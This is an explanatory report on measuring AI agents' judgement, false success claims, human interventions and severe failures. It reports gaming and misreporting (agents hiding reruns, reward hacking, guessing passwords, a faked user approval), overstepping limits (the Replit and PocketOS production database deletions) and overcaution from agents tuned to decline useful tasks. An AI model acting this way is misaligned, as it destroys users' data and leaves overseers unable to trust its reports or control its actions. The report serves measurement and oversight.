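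The agents often had the evidence they needed. In 272 decisions that called for stopping or diverting, the agent had correctly reported the result of the check, but it acted on that result in only 71 of them.

The scoring is strict, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of the reports judged the conclusions sound in 50% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or diverted and 75% of those where it should have continued. The gap in this sample was 25 points, compared with 73 under the strict scoring.

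Telling agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the job helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on the 52 decisions where it should have stopped or diverted, but fell from 82% to 67% on the 248 where it should have continued, so it gained about 29 correct decisions and lost about 37. The change is worthwhile if wrongly continuing is at least 1.3 times as harmful as wrongly stopping. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 17% to 44% on the decisions where it should have stopped or diverted, and did not fall on the others.

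Results also depend on how the instructions describe the rules. On 16 genetics tasks whose instructions explained both the rules and the consequences of breaking them, three GPT models made 62 of 72 stopping decisions correctly. When the instructions gave only the numerical limits, first-attempt accuracy fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. The genetics tasks differ from the industrial ones in several other ways, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference in results.

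### Declining everything

An agent that declines every task never fails, so a low failure rate alone doesn't show good judgement. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act on one version and decline or ask a question on the other. The agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined correctly on 65.4% of the others. Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and declined correctly on 79.0%. Each model attempted each task only once.

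Tuning an agent only to decline can make it less useful. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent impossible tasks, such as recovering 11 records when only five had ever existed. In 64 terminal tasks, the agent noticed the obstacle 54 times but declined for the right reason only 26 times. The team then used an automated search to find scaffold changes that made the agent decline more impossible tasks.

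With the new scaffold, the agent did much better on the tasks used in the search. But on new tasks in an online shop, it still correctly declined only eight of 32 impossible tasks, and the number of possible tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to nine. A separate search that also rewarded completing possible tasks produced a scaffold with which the agent still completed 19 possible tasks and correctly declined ten impossible ones, a gain of two that could easily be luck.

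### Forecasts from outside the agent

Since agents are overconfident, an outside observer might predict their results better than they do. Research on people supports this. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), people planning a task tend to focus on their plan and ignore how similar plans turned out, while observers rely more on past results and are less optimistic. The paper also found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, so observers can still be too optimistic.

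The simplest outside forecast is the agent's past success rate on similar tasks. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often on shop requests than on car insurance requests, so knowing only which department a request came from would have helped predict whether the agent would succeed.

A short record can mislead, however. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) describes a system that divides work among several agents and lowers an agent's score when there is little evidence about it:

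$$\text{score} = \mu - 0.5\sqrt{u}$$

Here μ is the agent's estimated success rate on similar tasks and *u* measures the uncertainty of that estimate. If we treat all success rates as equally likely at the start and use the variance for *u*, an agent with four successes in four attempts scores 0.76, while one with 85 in 100 scores 0.83. We could also use the score to decide whether to give a task to a person. It is less helpful for new kinds of work, and tasks that look similar may differ in difficulty, as Answer.AI found with Devin.

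*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested outside control on 16 older models. Telling a model how accurate its confidence had been in different subjects made no significant difference. But when a separate program restricted what the model could do alone in its weak subjects, the share of work in those subjects that it attempted alone and got wrong fell from 60% to 14%. This measure doesn't count handovers as failures, so a program that made the model hand over everything would score 0%. To judge the program, we would also need to know how many handovers were unnecessary.

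A second model may not predict an agent's success any better than the agent itself. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before the work began, whether a fix would pass. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes above those of other models, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's fixes above its own. Both were overconfident whichever model had written the fix.

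Training can also improve an agent's own forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, on simulated household tasks and rewarded it at every step for stating a confidence close to the final result. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones. No agent can do the latter before its first action, because every trial of a task starts from the same state. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, the best possible forecast before a run is a 50% chance of success.

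## False claims of success

When an agent finishes a run, it normally writes a short report, which the user relies on to decide whether the task needs more work. A *false success claim* is a report that a task is complete when it isn't. Two rates measure how often this happens, and people often confuse them. The *misreporting rate* is the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. The *claim error rate* is the share of reported successes that are failures.

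Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these results.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Task failed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The misreporting rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%, and the claim error rate is 20 out of 90, or 22%. Users experience the claim error rate, because they receive 90 reports of success and can't tell which 20 are wrong.

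If *p* is the agent's success rate and *m* its misreporting rate, and it reports every real success as a success, then

$$\text{claim error rate} = \frac{m(1-p)}{p + m(1-p)}$$

The next table keeps *m* at 67% and changes only the success rate.

| Success rate | Misreporting rate | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% | 22% |
| 90% | 67% | 7% |
| 99% | 67% | 0.7% |

The claim error rate falls as an agent succeeds more often, even if it misreports the same share of its failures, because it has fewer failures to misreport. As a result, an agent that misreports a larger share of its failures can still be more likely to be right when it claims success. An agent that succeeds half the time and misreports only one failure in ten has a claim error rate of 9%, which is worse than the 7% in the third row. But if the owner of the 90% agent starts giving it jobs it completes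 only half the time, its claim error rate rises from 7% to 40%.

An owner can estimate both rates without checking every run. In the example, checking a random sample of the 90 reported successes would show that about 22% were wrong, or about 20 in total. Adding the ten failures that the agent admitted gives 30 failures, and 20 out of 30 is the misreporting rate. (This assumes that the admitted failures really were failures.)

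### Research write-ups that leave things out

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of training a language model. The method had to beat a strong existing one, and Epoch compared the gains with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

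Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. The figure was 15% after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good results. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Both agents had recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 noted that the sole aim of its own was to "fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 referred to the reruns briefly and left them out for part of the measurements, while Sol's write-up said nothing about them.

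Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out what a reader most needed to know. Researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduced the benefit of using an agent.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human technique, had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique. It had searched the provided code for the technique's name but never mentioned the technique in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main new idea, although that change contributed little to its score.

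Epoch's test covers a few agents on one research problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents misreport their results. It does show that a yes-or-no definition of a false claim is too narrow for research, where the reader also needs to know how many attempts the agent made and which ones it left out of its report.

### What AI companies measure

AI companies publish some figures on false reports in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, released in September.

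Anthropic used an automated classifier to search training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that several models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls this behaviour "lying about its own work", though a contradiction alone doesn't show that the model meant to deceive.

These figures are shares of all episodes, whether the model succeeded or failed, so they are neither misreporting rates nor claim error rates. In the example of 100 tasks, the equivalent figure is 20%. If Mythos 5.1 had failed a third of its episodes and all the flagged reports came from those failures, its misreporting rate would be 0.54%. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases.

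Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test of how honestly models summarise coding work, taken from the system card that Anthropic published in June. In that test, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 4.6's rate on another of Anthropic's measures is 0.46%. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the choice of cases and from what each test counts as dishonest. Anyone who quotes a single "lying rate" for a model therefore needs to say which test it came from.

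Anthropic's third measurement is an audit in which one model invents situations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the results. The audit of Mythos 5.1 covered about 4,100 sessions. One score measures false completion claims, which Anthropic defines as claiming that a task is "complete, successful, or verified when it is not". Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this less than earlier models. But the scores reflect severity as well as frequency, and the situations aren't typical of normal use, so Anthropic recommends the scores mainly for comparing models.

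In the same audit, Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models on important omissions and failures to disclose careless work. The agents in Epoch's test misled readers mostly by leaving things out, so reducing outright false claims may not make write-ups like theirs much less misleading.

Models may also behave differently in an audit if they recognise it as a test. Anthropic examined the models' internal states for signs of this, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. In 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November, the analysis linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The real rate of false claims in ordinary work could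 therefore be higher than the audit suggests.

According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also describes "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The statement gives no rate, so we can't compare it with Anthropic's figures.

### When the checker declares a false success

All these rates depend on knowing which runs succeeded, and the program that decides this can be wrong. In August 2025, METR compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. One task asked for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji.

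METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. The agent, which couldn't see these tests, passed them on 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, one per task. They found that none, including the four that had passed every test, could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

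| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

If we treat a passed test as a claim that the work is ready to merge, all four claims were false. With four cases, the calculation used for a run of successes gives a 95% lower limit of 47% on that error rate. But if we treat a pass as a claim that the main function works, only one of the four was false. The tests were reasonably good at checking what the code did but weren't designed to check its documentation or style.

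METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had taken. METR's staff made these rough estimates, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, whereas a private script may not need documentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and METR used a basic scaffold.

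Later models still fall short when people judge the whole of their work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded agents on jobs such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards Epoch expects of its staff. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score measures how much of each job the agents completed, not whether code is ready to merge, so it can't show how far the gap METR found has closed.

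Cheating can also lead a checker to record a false success. In the 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Accepting the cheating would therefore have made the estimate at least about 24 times as long.

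### Why agents report failures as successes

Suppose an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. The log of the run can narrow down the cause. If the refund tool returned an error, the agent missed or ignored it. If the tool returned nothing useful and the agent never looked at the account, it failed to verify the refund. If the agent noted in its reasoning that the refund had failed but told the customer the opposite, we have some evidence that it misreported deliberately.

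Agents often miss tool errors in office work. Most failed trials on ThinkingBox looked finished, and most involved an unresolved tool error or a similar obstacle. Scaffolds could prevent some false claims by keeping a job open until all errors are resolved.

Other false claims come from weak self-checks. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its own staff used Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that does this may report success without detecting that it has failed. A model with poor research judgement could also oversell its results unintentionally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

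Training can make the problem worse if it rewards work that only appears finished. In reinforcement learning, a run that fools the checker earns the same reward as a real success, so the model becomes more likely to repeat that behavior. Anthropic found an example while training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer. Some tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, and it earned rewards by guessing common ones. The company then tested its models on login screens in tasks that hadn't rewarded guessing. Every model tried to guess or find a password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the login screen in about 20% of runs.

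Anthropic's audit flagged around half of its computer-use training tasks for rewarding cheating or leaving an easy way to cheat, and Anthropic removed them from future training. The audit is good evidence that models learn shortcuts from faulty rewards and use them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about false reports, because Anthropic didn't compare how models trained with and without the faulty tasks described their work.

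Deliberate misreporting is the hardest cause to establish. Epoch's agents recognised that their reruns would inflate the results, then said little or nothing about the reruns. This suggests intent, but Owen and Bye think the behaviour could reflect intentional cheating, real confusion or a lack of coherence over a long job. Studies of a model's internal state can add evidence that its written reasoning doesn't contain. Anthropic reports signs of "knowing fabrication" in Mythos 5.1 from such studies. It also found a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Neither finding shows what share of false success claims is deliberate.

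### Checking the claims

The most direct remedy is to check the final state without relying on the agent's report. In the hotel example from ThinkingBox, a program that reread the booking would have found the list of special requests still empty. If such a check caught 18 of the 20 false claims in the 100-task example and rejected no real successes, the claim error rate would fall from 22% to 3%.

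A business usually can't check every record as a benchmark does, but it can check individual facts, such as whether a payment arrived or a file exists. METR's comparison shows how much an automated check can miss when it doesn't test every part of the job. The agent also must not be able to alter the check or read the answers.

An owner can also require evidence with each claim, such as test output or a transaction number. This works best if the scaffold collects the evidence, because an agent that writes its own can invent it. In one case at Anthropic, software required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied the requirement by quoting an approval the user had never written. Anthropic found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored.

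Real evidence can still mislead if the agent chooses which parts to show. The scores in Epoch's test could all have come from real training runs and still misled the reader, because the reader didn't know how many runs the agent had made. An automatic record of every run would have exposed the problem.

The third remedy is to have a second model review the first one's work. Suppose the reviewer flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In the example, it would flag 16 of the 20 false claims and seven of the 70 true ones. A person would then examine 23 reports instead of 90, and the claim error rate among the remaining 67 would be 6%. Adding another reviewer would help only if it caught mistakes the first reviewer missed.

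Reviewers do better when they can see the underlying work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers who could also see the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code, found three kinds of failure. An AI reviewer may also favour work attributed to its own model family. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them.

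A reviewer's warnings also become less useful as the agent improves. If the agent in the example succeeded 99% of the time and still misreported two-thirds of its failures, 1,000 runs would include about seven false claims. The same reviewer would flag about five of them, along with 99 true claims. Only about one warning in 20 would be correct, and after so many false alarms a person might well ignore the correct ones too.

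## Counting human interventions

An agent's success rate can mislead even when its reports are accurate, because a person may have helped it. Suppose an agent finished 90 of 100 tasks, but a person stepped in on 35 of those 90. The agent finished only 55 tasks without help, so its *unassisted success rate* is 55%.

If the owner removed the supervisor, the success rate would probably be between 55% and 90%, because some of the help may have been unnecessary. For example, if the agent would have recovered by itself on ten of the 35 tasks, it would have finished 65 alone. To find out, the owner could copy the agent and its environment at each intervention and let the copy continue without help, preferably several times.

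### What to count

An *intervention* is a human action that stops, corrects or takes over from an agent during a task. A useful count keeps interventions separate from people's other interactions with agents.

| Type of contact | Example | Who starts it | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user allows a command to run | The software | Only if the user refuses or changes the action |
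| Clarifying question | The agent asks which of two customers to refund | The agent | No |
| Correction | The user points out that the agent is editing the wrong file | The user | Yes |
| Takeover | The user finishes a booking by hand | Usually the user | Yes |

A clarifying question isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, since a good employee would also ask about an ambiguous request. On τ-bench and ThinkingBox, the simulated user answers questions as part of the task, so the success rates already include that help. Handovers that an agent starts because it predicts it will fail should also be counted separately.

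Suppose supervisors intervened 60 times in the 100 tasks, which took the agent 50 hours over 25 sessions. There are several ways to report this.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | 60 / 100 | 0.6 |
| Interventions per session | 60 / 25 | 2.4 |
| Interventions per hour | 60 / 50 | 1.2 |
| Average time between interventions | 50 hours / 60 | 50 minutes |
| Share of tasks finished without help | 55 / 100 | 55% |

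If the agent became twice as fast but made the same mistakes, interventions per hour would double to 2.4, even though the same work would need the same amount of help. Interventions per session would change if people fit more tasks into each session. Interventions per task and the share of tasks finished without help avoid both problems, but they still depend on how hard the tasks are.

A count also gives a one-word correction the same weight as an hour of manual work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites, therefore adds *intervention intensity*, the number of steps the human takes divided by the number the agent takes. If the agent takes 40 steps and the human takes 10, the intensity is 0.25. The paper also measures how far into a task people step in and how often they hand control back afterwards.

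The number of interventions can vary several-fold depending on what counts as one. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs. The user intervened 29 times, for about five minutes each time. Ten of these interventions clarified the task, six corrected an agent that had gone off track, and three were restarts after timeouts or similar limits. The total excludes four other quick fixes, such as restarting an agent that had stopped responding. The agents asked for help 125 times, but another agent standing in for the user handled 96 of those requests. That is about five interventions per program if the goal is to measure human time, or about 21 requests if it is to measure how often the system got stuck.

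### California's disengagement reports

Makers of self-driving cars had to count interventions long before AI agents were common. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report every *disengagement*. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined this as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant switching off the technology for safety. Companies had to describe the cause of each disengagement, the type of road and who or what initiated it.

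News reports often used the results to rank companies. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported an average of 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise. Miles per disengagement is the driving equivalent of the average time between interventions.

Such comparisons had several weaknesses. One was that they didn't account for the type of road. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 10,000 miles on freeways and one every 1,000 miles on city streets. A company that does 90% of its driving on freeways would report about 5,300 miles per disengagement. A company that uses the same car but does 90% of its driving in the city would report about 1,100. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement, but they reported their total miles only by car and month, so readers couldn't calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets.

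Companies also had "considerable leeway" in deciding what the rule covered, as Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (2018) pointed out. If a driver braked for a cyclist whom the car would probably have avoided, one company might report the event and another might not. Even the state has described the rule in different ways. The regulation covered failures and any takeovers needed for safety, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old one as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

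The measure also rewarded the wrong behaviour. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would put people on the road at more risk without making the car drive any better.

The California DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The last set, its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), recorded more than nine million miles of test driving in a year. The reports left out simulations, tests in other states and cars operating under a permit for commercial service.

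On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that drop disengagement reports, which the department says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some of those who commented on the draft had also argued that reporting routine takeovers would be a burden. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the replacements. Besides crashes and miles driven, companies must now report:

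- takeovers by a test driver after a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably
- *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it
- hard braking by test cars on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour

The rules require monthly reports of takeovers and immobilisations, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect. According to the California DMV, companies must report a takeover after a system failure even if a simulation predicts the car would have been fine without it.

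A cautious driver's takeovers no longer make a company look worse, unless a malfunction prompted them. The company still has to decide whether one did, which leaves some room for interpretation. Immobilisations and hard braking depend much less on judgement. Someone has to fetch a stranded car, and the rules define hard braking as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second.

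### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed data on AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked on each *turn*, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February or because people brought different work after the holidays. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Longer turns also don't prove greater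 ability, since a slower agent takes longer too.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Supervision would therefore appear to fall with experience if measured by manual approvals, but rise if measured by interruptions.

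Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have supervised it differently from other users even in their first sessions.

Many interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake by the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort them by cause. In 32%, users provided missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% they had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. Counting every interruption as a failure would make the agent look less reliable than it was.

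Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests the agent improved, but Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The success figure also covers only the hardest of four categories, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions, so interventions could also have fallen because staff started using the agent for more easy jobs.

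Independent data gives a different picture of how much correction agents need. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% they objected to the result, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. A count of interruptions alone would therefore miss about nine out of ten of the times when users pushed back. (A language model did the sorting, after the team had compared its judgements with people's.)

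The two studies also differ on whether Claude Code or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns. The developers who share their logs are early adopters and may not be typical, and the two teams may have defined a clarifying question differently.

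### Better agents, easier tasks or less attention

Fewer interventions may mean that the agent has improved, but they may also mean that its tasks have become easier or that its supervisor has stopped looking closely. If an agent makes *E* errors, the supervisor notices a share *d* of them, and *U* interventions are unnecessary, then

$$\text{interventions} = E \times d + U$$

We can't tell from a lower count alone which of these has changed. The next table shows three ways interventions could fall from 36 to 18 in 100 tasks. We assume that each task has at most one error, that the supervisor never intervenes unnecessarily, and that any error the supervisor misses causes the task to fail.

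| Situation | Errors | Share noticed | Interventions | Errors missed | Tasks done correctly without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| Better agent | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Easier tasks | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Less attentive supervisor | 40 | 45% | 18 | 22 | 60 |

In each of the last three rows, 82 tasks end without an intervention. If the agent reports all of them as successes, the owner sees an unassisted success rate of 82%. With the less attentive supervisor, the true rate is 60%, the same as before.

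Intervention counts depend on whether users are paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Such a user could click "approve" a hundred times and provide almost no supervision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The others may check the work afterwards, but if they rarely intervene, that is little evidence that the agent is reliable.

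Humans may also supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls by customers' agents on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

SWE-chat shows that users don't always object more often when an agent's code has more security flaws. It compares sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code added to the project with sessions in which the user and agent shared the writing. Users objected about equally often in both, but an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in the shared code. Users also kept more of the agent's output when it wrote almost all the code (65%, compared with 56%), which Baumann and colleagues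 say could reflect better output or "lower user scrutiny". The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that users were careless.

#### Auditing unattended runs

An owner can look for missed errors by checking a random sample of the runs in which nobody intervened. Suppose an auditor checks 20 of the 82 such runs in the example. If the agent or the tasks had changed, two of the 82 would be wrong, and the auditor would have a 57% chance of finding no errors. If the supervisor had become less attentive, 22 would be wrong. The auditor would find about five of them on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand.

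The sample has to be random. If the auditor checks only the runs that customers complain about, he or she will miss errors that customers don't notice. The auditor also has to check the final records, because an agent may falsely report success.

#### Keeping the tasks the same

An audit can't show whether the agent improved or the tasks got easier, because either change would leave two errors. To find out, the owner can run the old and new agents without a supervisor on the same tasks, from the same starting states. If their success rates are about equal, the tasks have probably become easier.

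A randomised experiment can do something similar in normal use. *Wink* (2026) tested a system that helps coding agents recover when they go off track. In a live A/B test, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the agent had this system. A well-run A/B test gives both groups similar engineers and tasks, so easier work probably doesn't explain the difference. Engineers might still have watched less closely because the agent seemed to be working well. The share of tool calls that failed fell only slightly, from 5.29% to 5.07%. But that measure doesn't depend on how closely engineers watch, so it supports a small real improvement.

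#### Planting errors

An owner can measure a supervisor's attention directly by planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor notices. For example, the owner could submit a refund to the wrong account for approval in a copy of the payment system, where no money moves if the supervisor misses the error.

If the supervisor notices 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of *d* is 90%, and 18 interventions on real errors mean the agent made about 20. If the supervisor notices only nine, the estimate is 45%, and the same 18 interventions mean it made about 40. Twenty planted errors are barely enough to distinguish these cases, because the 95% ranges for *d*, about 68% to 99% and 23% to 68%, meet at about 68%.

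The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the agent's real mistakes. If they are more obvious, the supervisor will seem more attentive than they really are. If they are much more frequent, the supervisor will learn to expect them and look harder than usual. Spreading them over several months makes the test more realistic, but the agent may change during that time.

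## Measuring the worst failures

A supervisor can correct most of an agent's errors, but some cause damage before anyone can step in. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's *production database*, which holds the live data behind a published product. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

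Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, repeating this eleven times in capital letters. A file of standing instructions also required it to show every proposed change and wait for permission. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, which uses Lemkin's screenshots, the database appeared empty to the agent, and it ran "npm run db:push", a command that normally updates a database's structure to match the code.

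When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had acted without permission. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," although the work had taken nine days. The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he couldn't undo the deletion and that there were no backups. Lemkin restored the data himself. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have been guessing. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

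Replit had been using one database for both development and production. It responded by separating the two, making it easier to restore data, and giving the agent access to the documentation. It also planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit's *Development and production databases* now states that the agent can read production data but can't change it. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them. Some older apps may still share one database.

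### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar deletion happened nine months later at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent searched for a token (a password that programs use) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

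The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. That rule was about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so it didn't strictly cover databases.

The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. It eventually recovered everything, according to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

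| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Direct access to production data | A token for the whole hosting account |
| Written rules | Ask before making any change | No destructive git commands unless asked |
| Confirmation | Nothing stopped the command | Required on Railway's website, but not for commands sent by programs |
| Backups | Available, though the agent denied it | Deleted or hidden from the customer, but Railway kept others elsewhere |
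| Main change afterwards | The agent can't change production data | Every deletion can be undone for 48 hours |

Crane says that every Railway token had full permissions, while Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the agent found a token that could do far more than the token's original job required.

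### The same average loss with different risks

A benchmark that counts failures would record each of these deletions as one failed run, just as it would a misspelt name. Adding up the cost of failures is better, but the average can hide how large the worst losses are. An agent that loses $10 in a tenth of its runs has the same average loss, $1 a run, as one that loses $10,000 once in 10,000 runs.

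| | Loses $10 in 1 run in 10 | Loses $10,000 in 1 run in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
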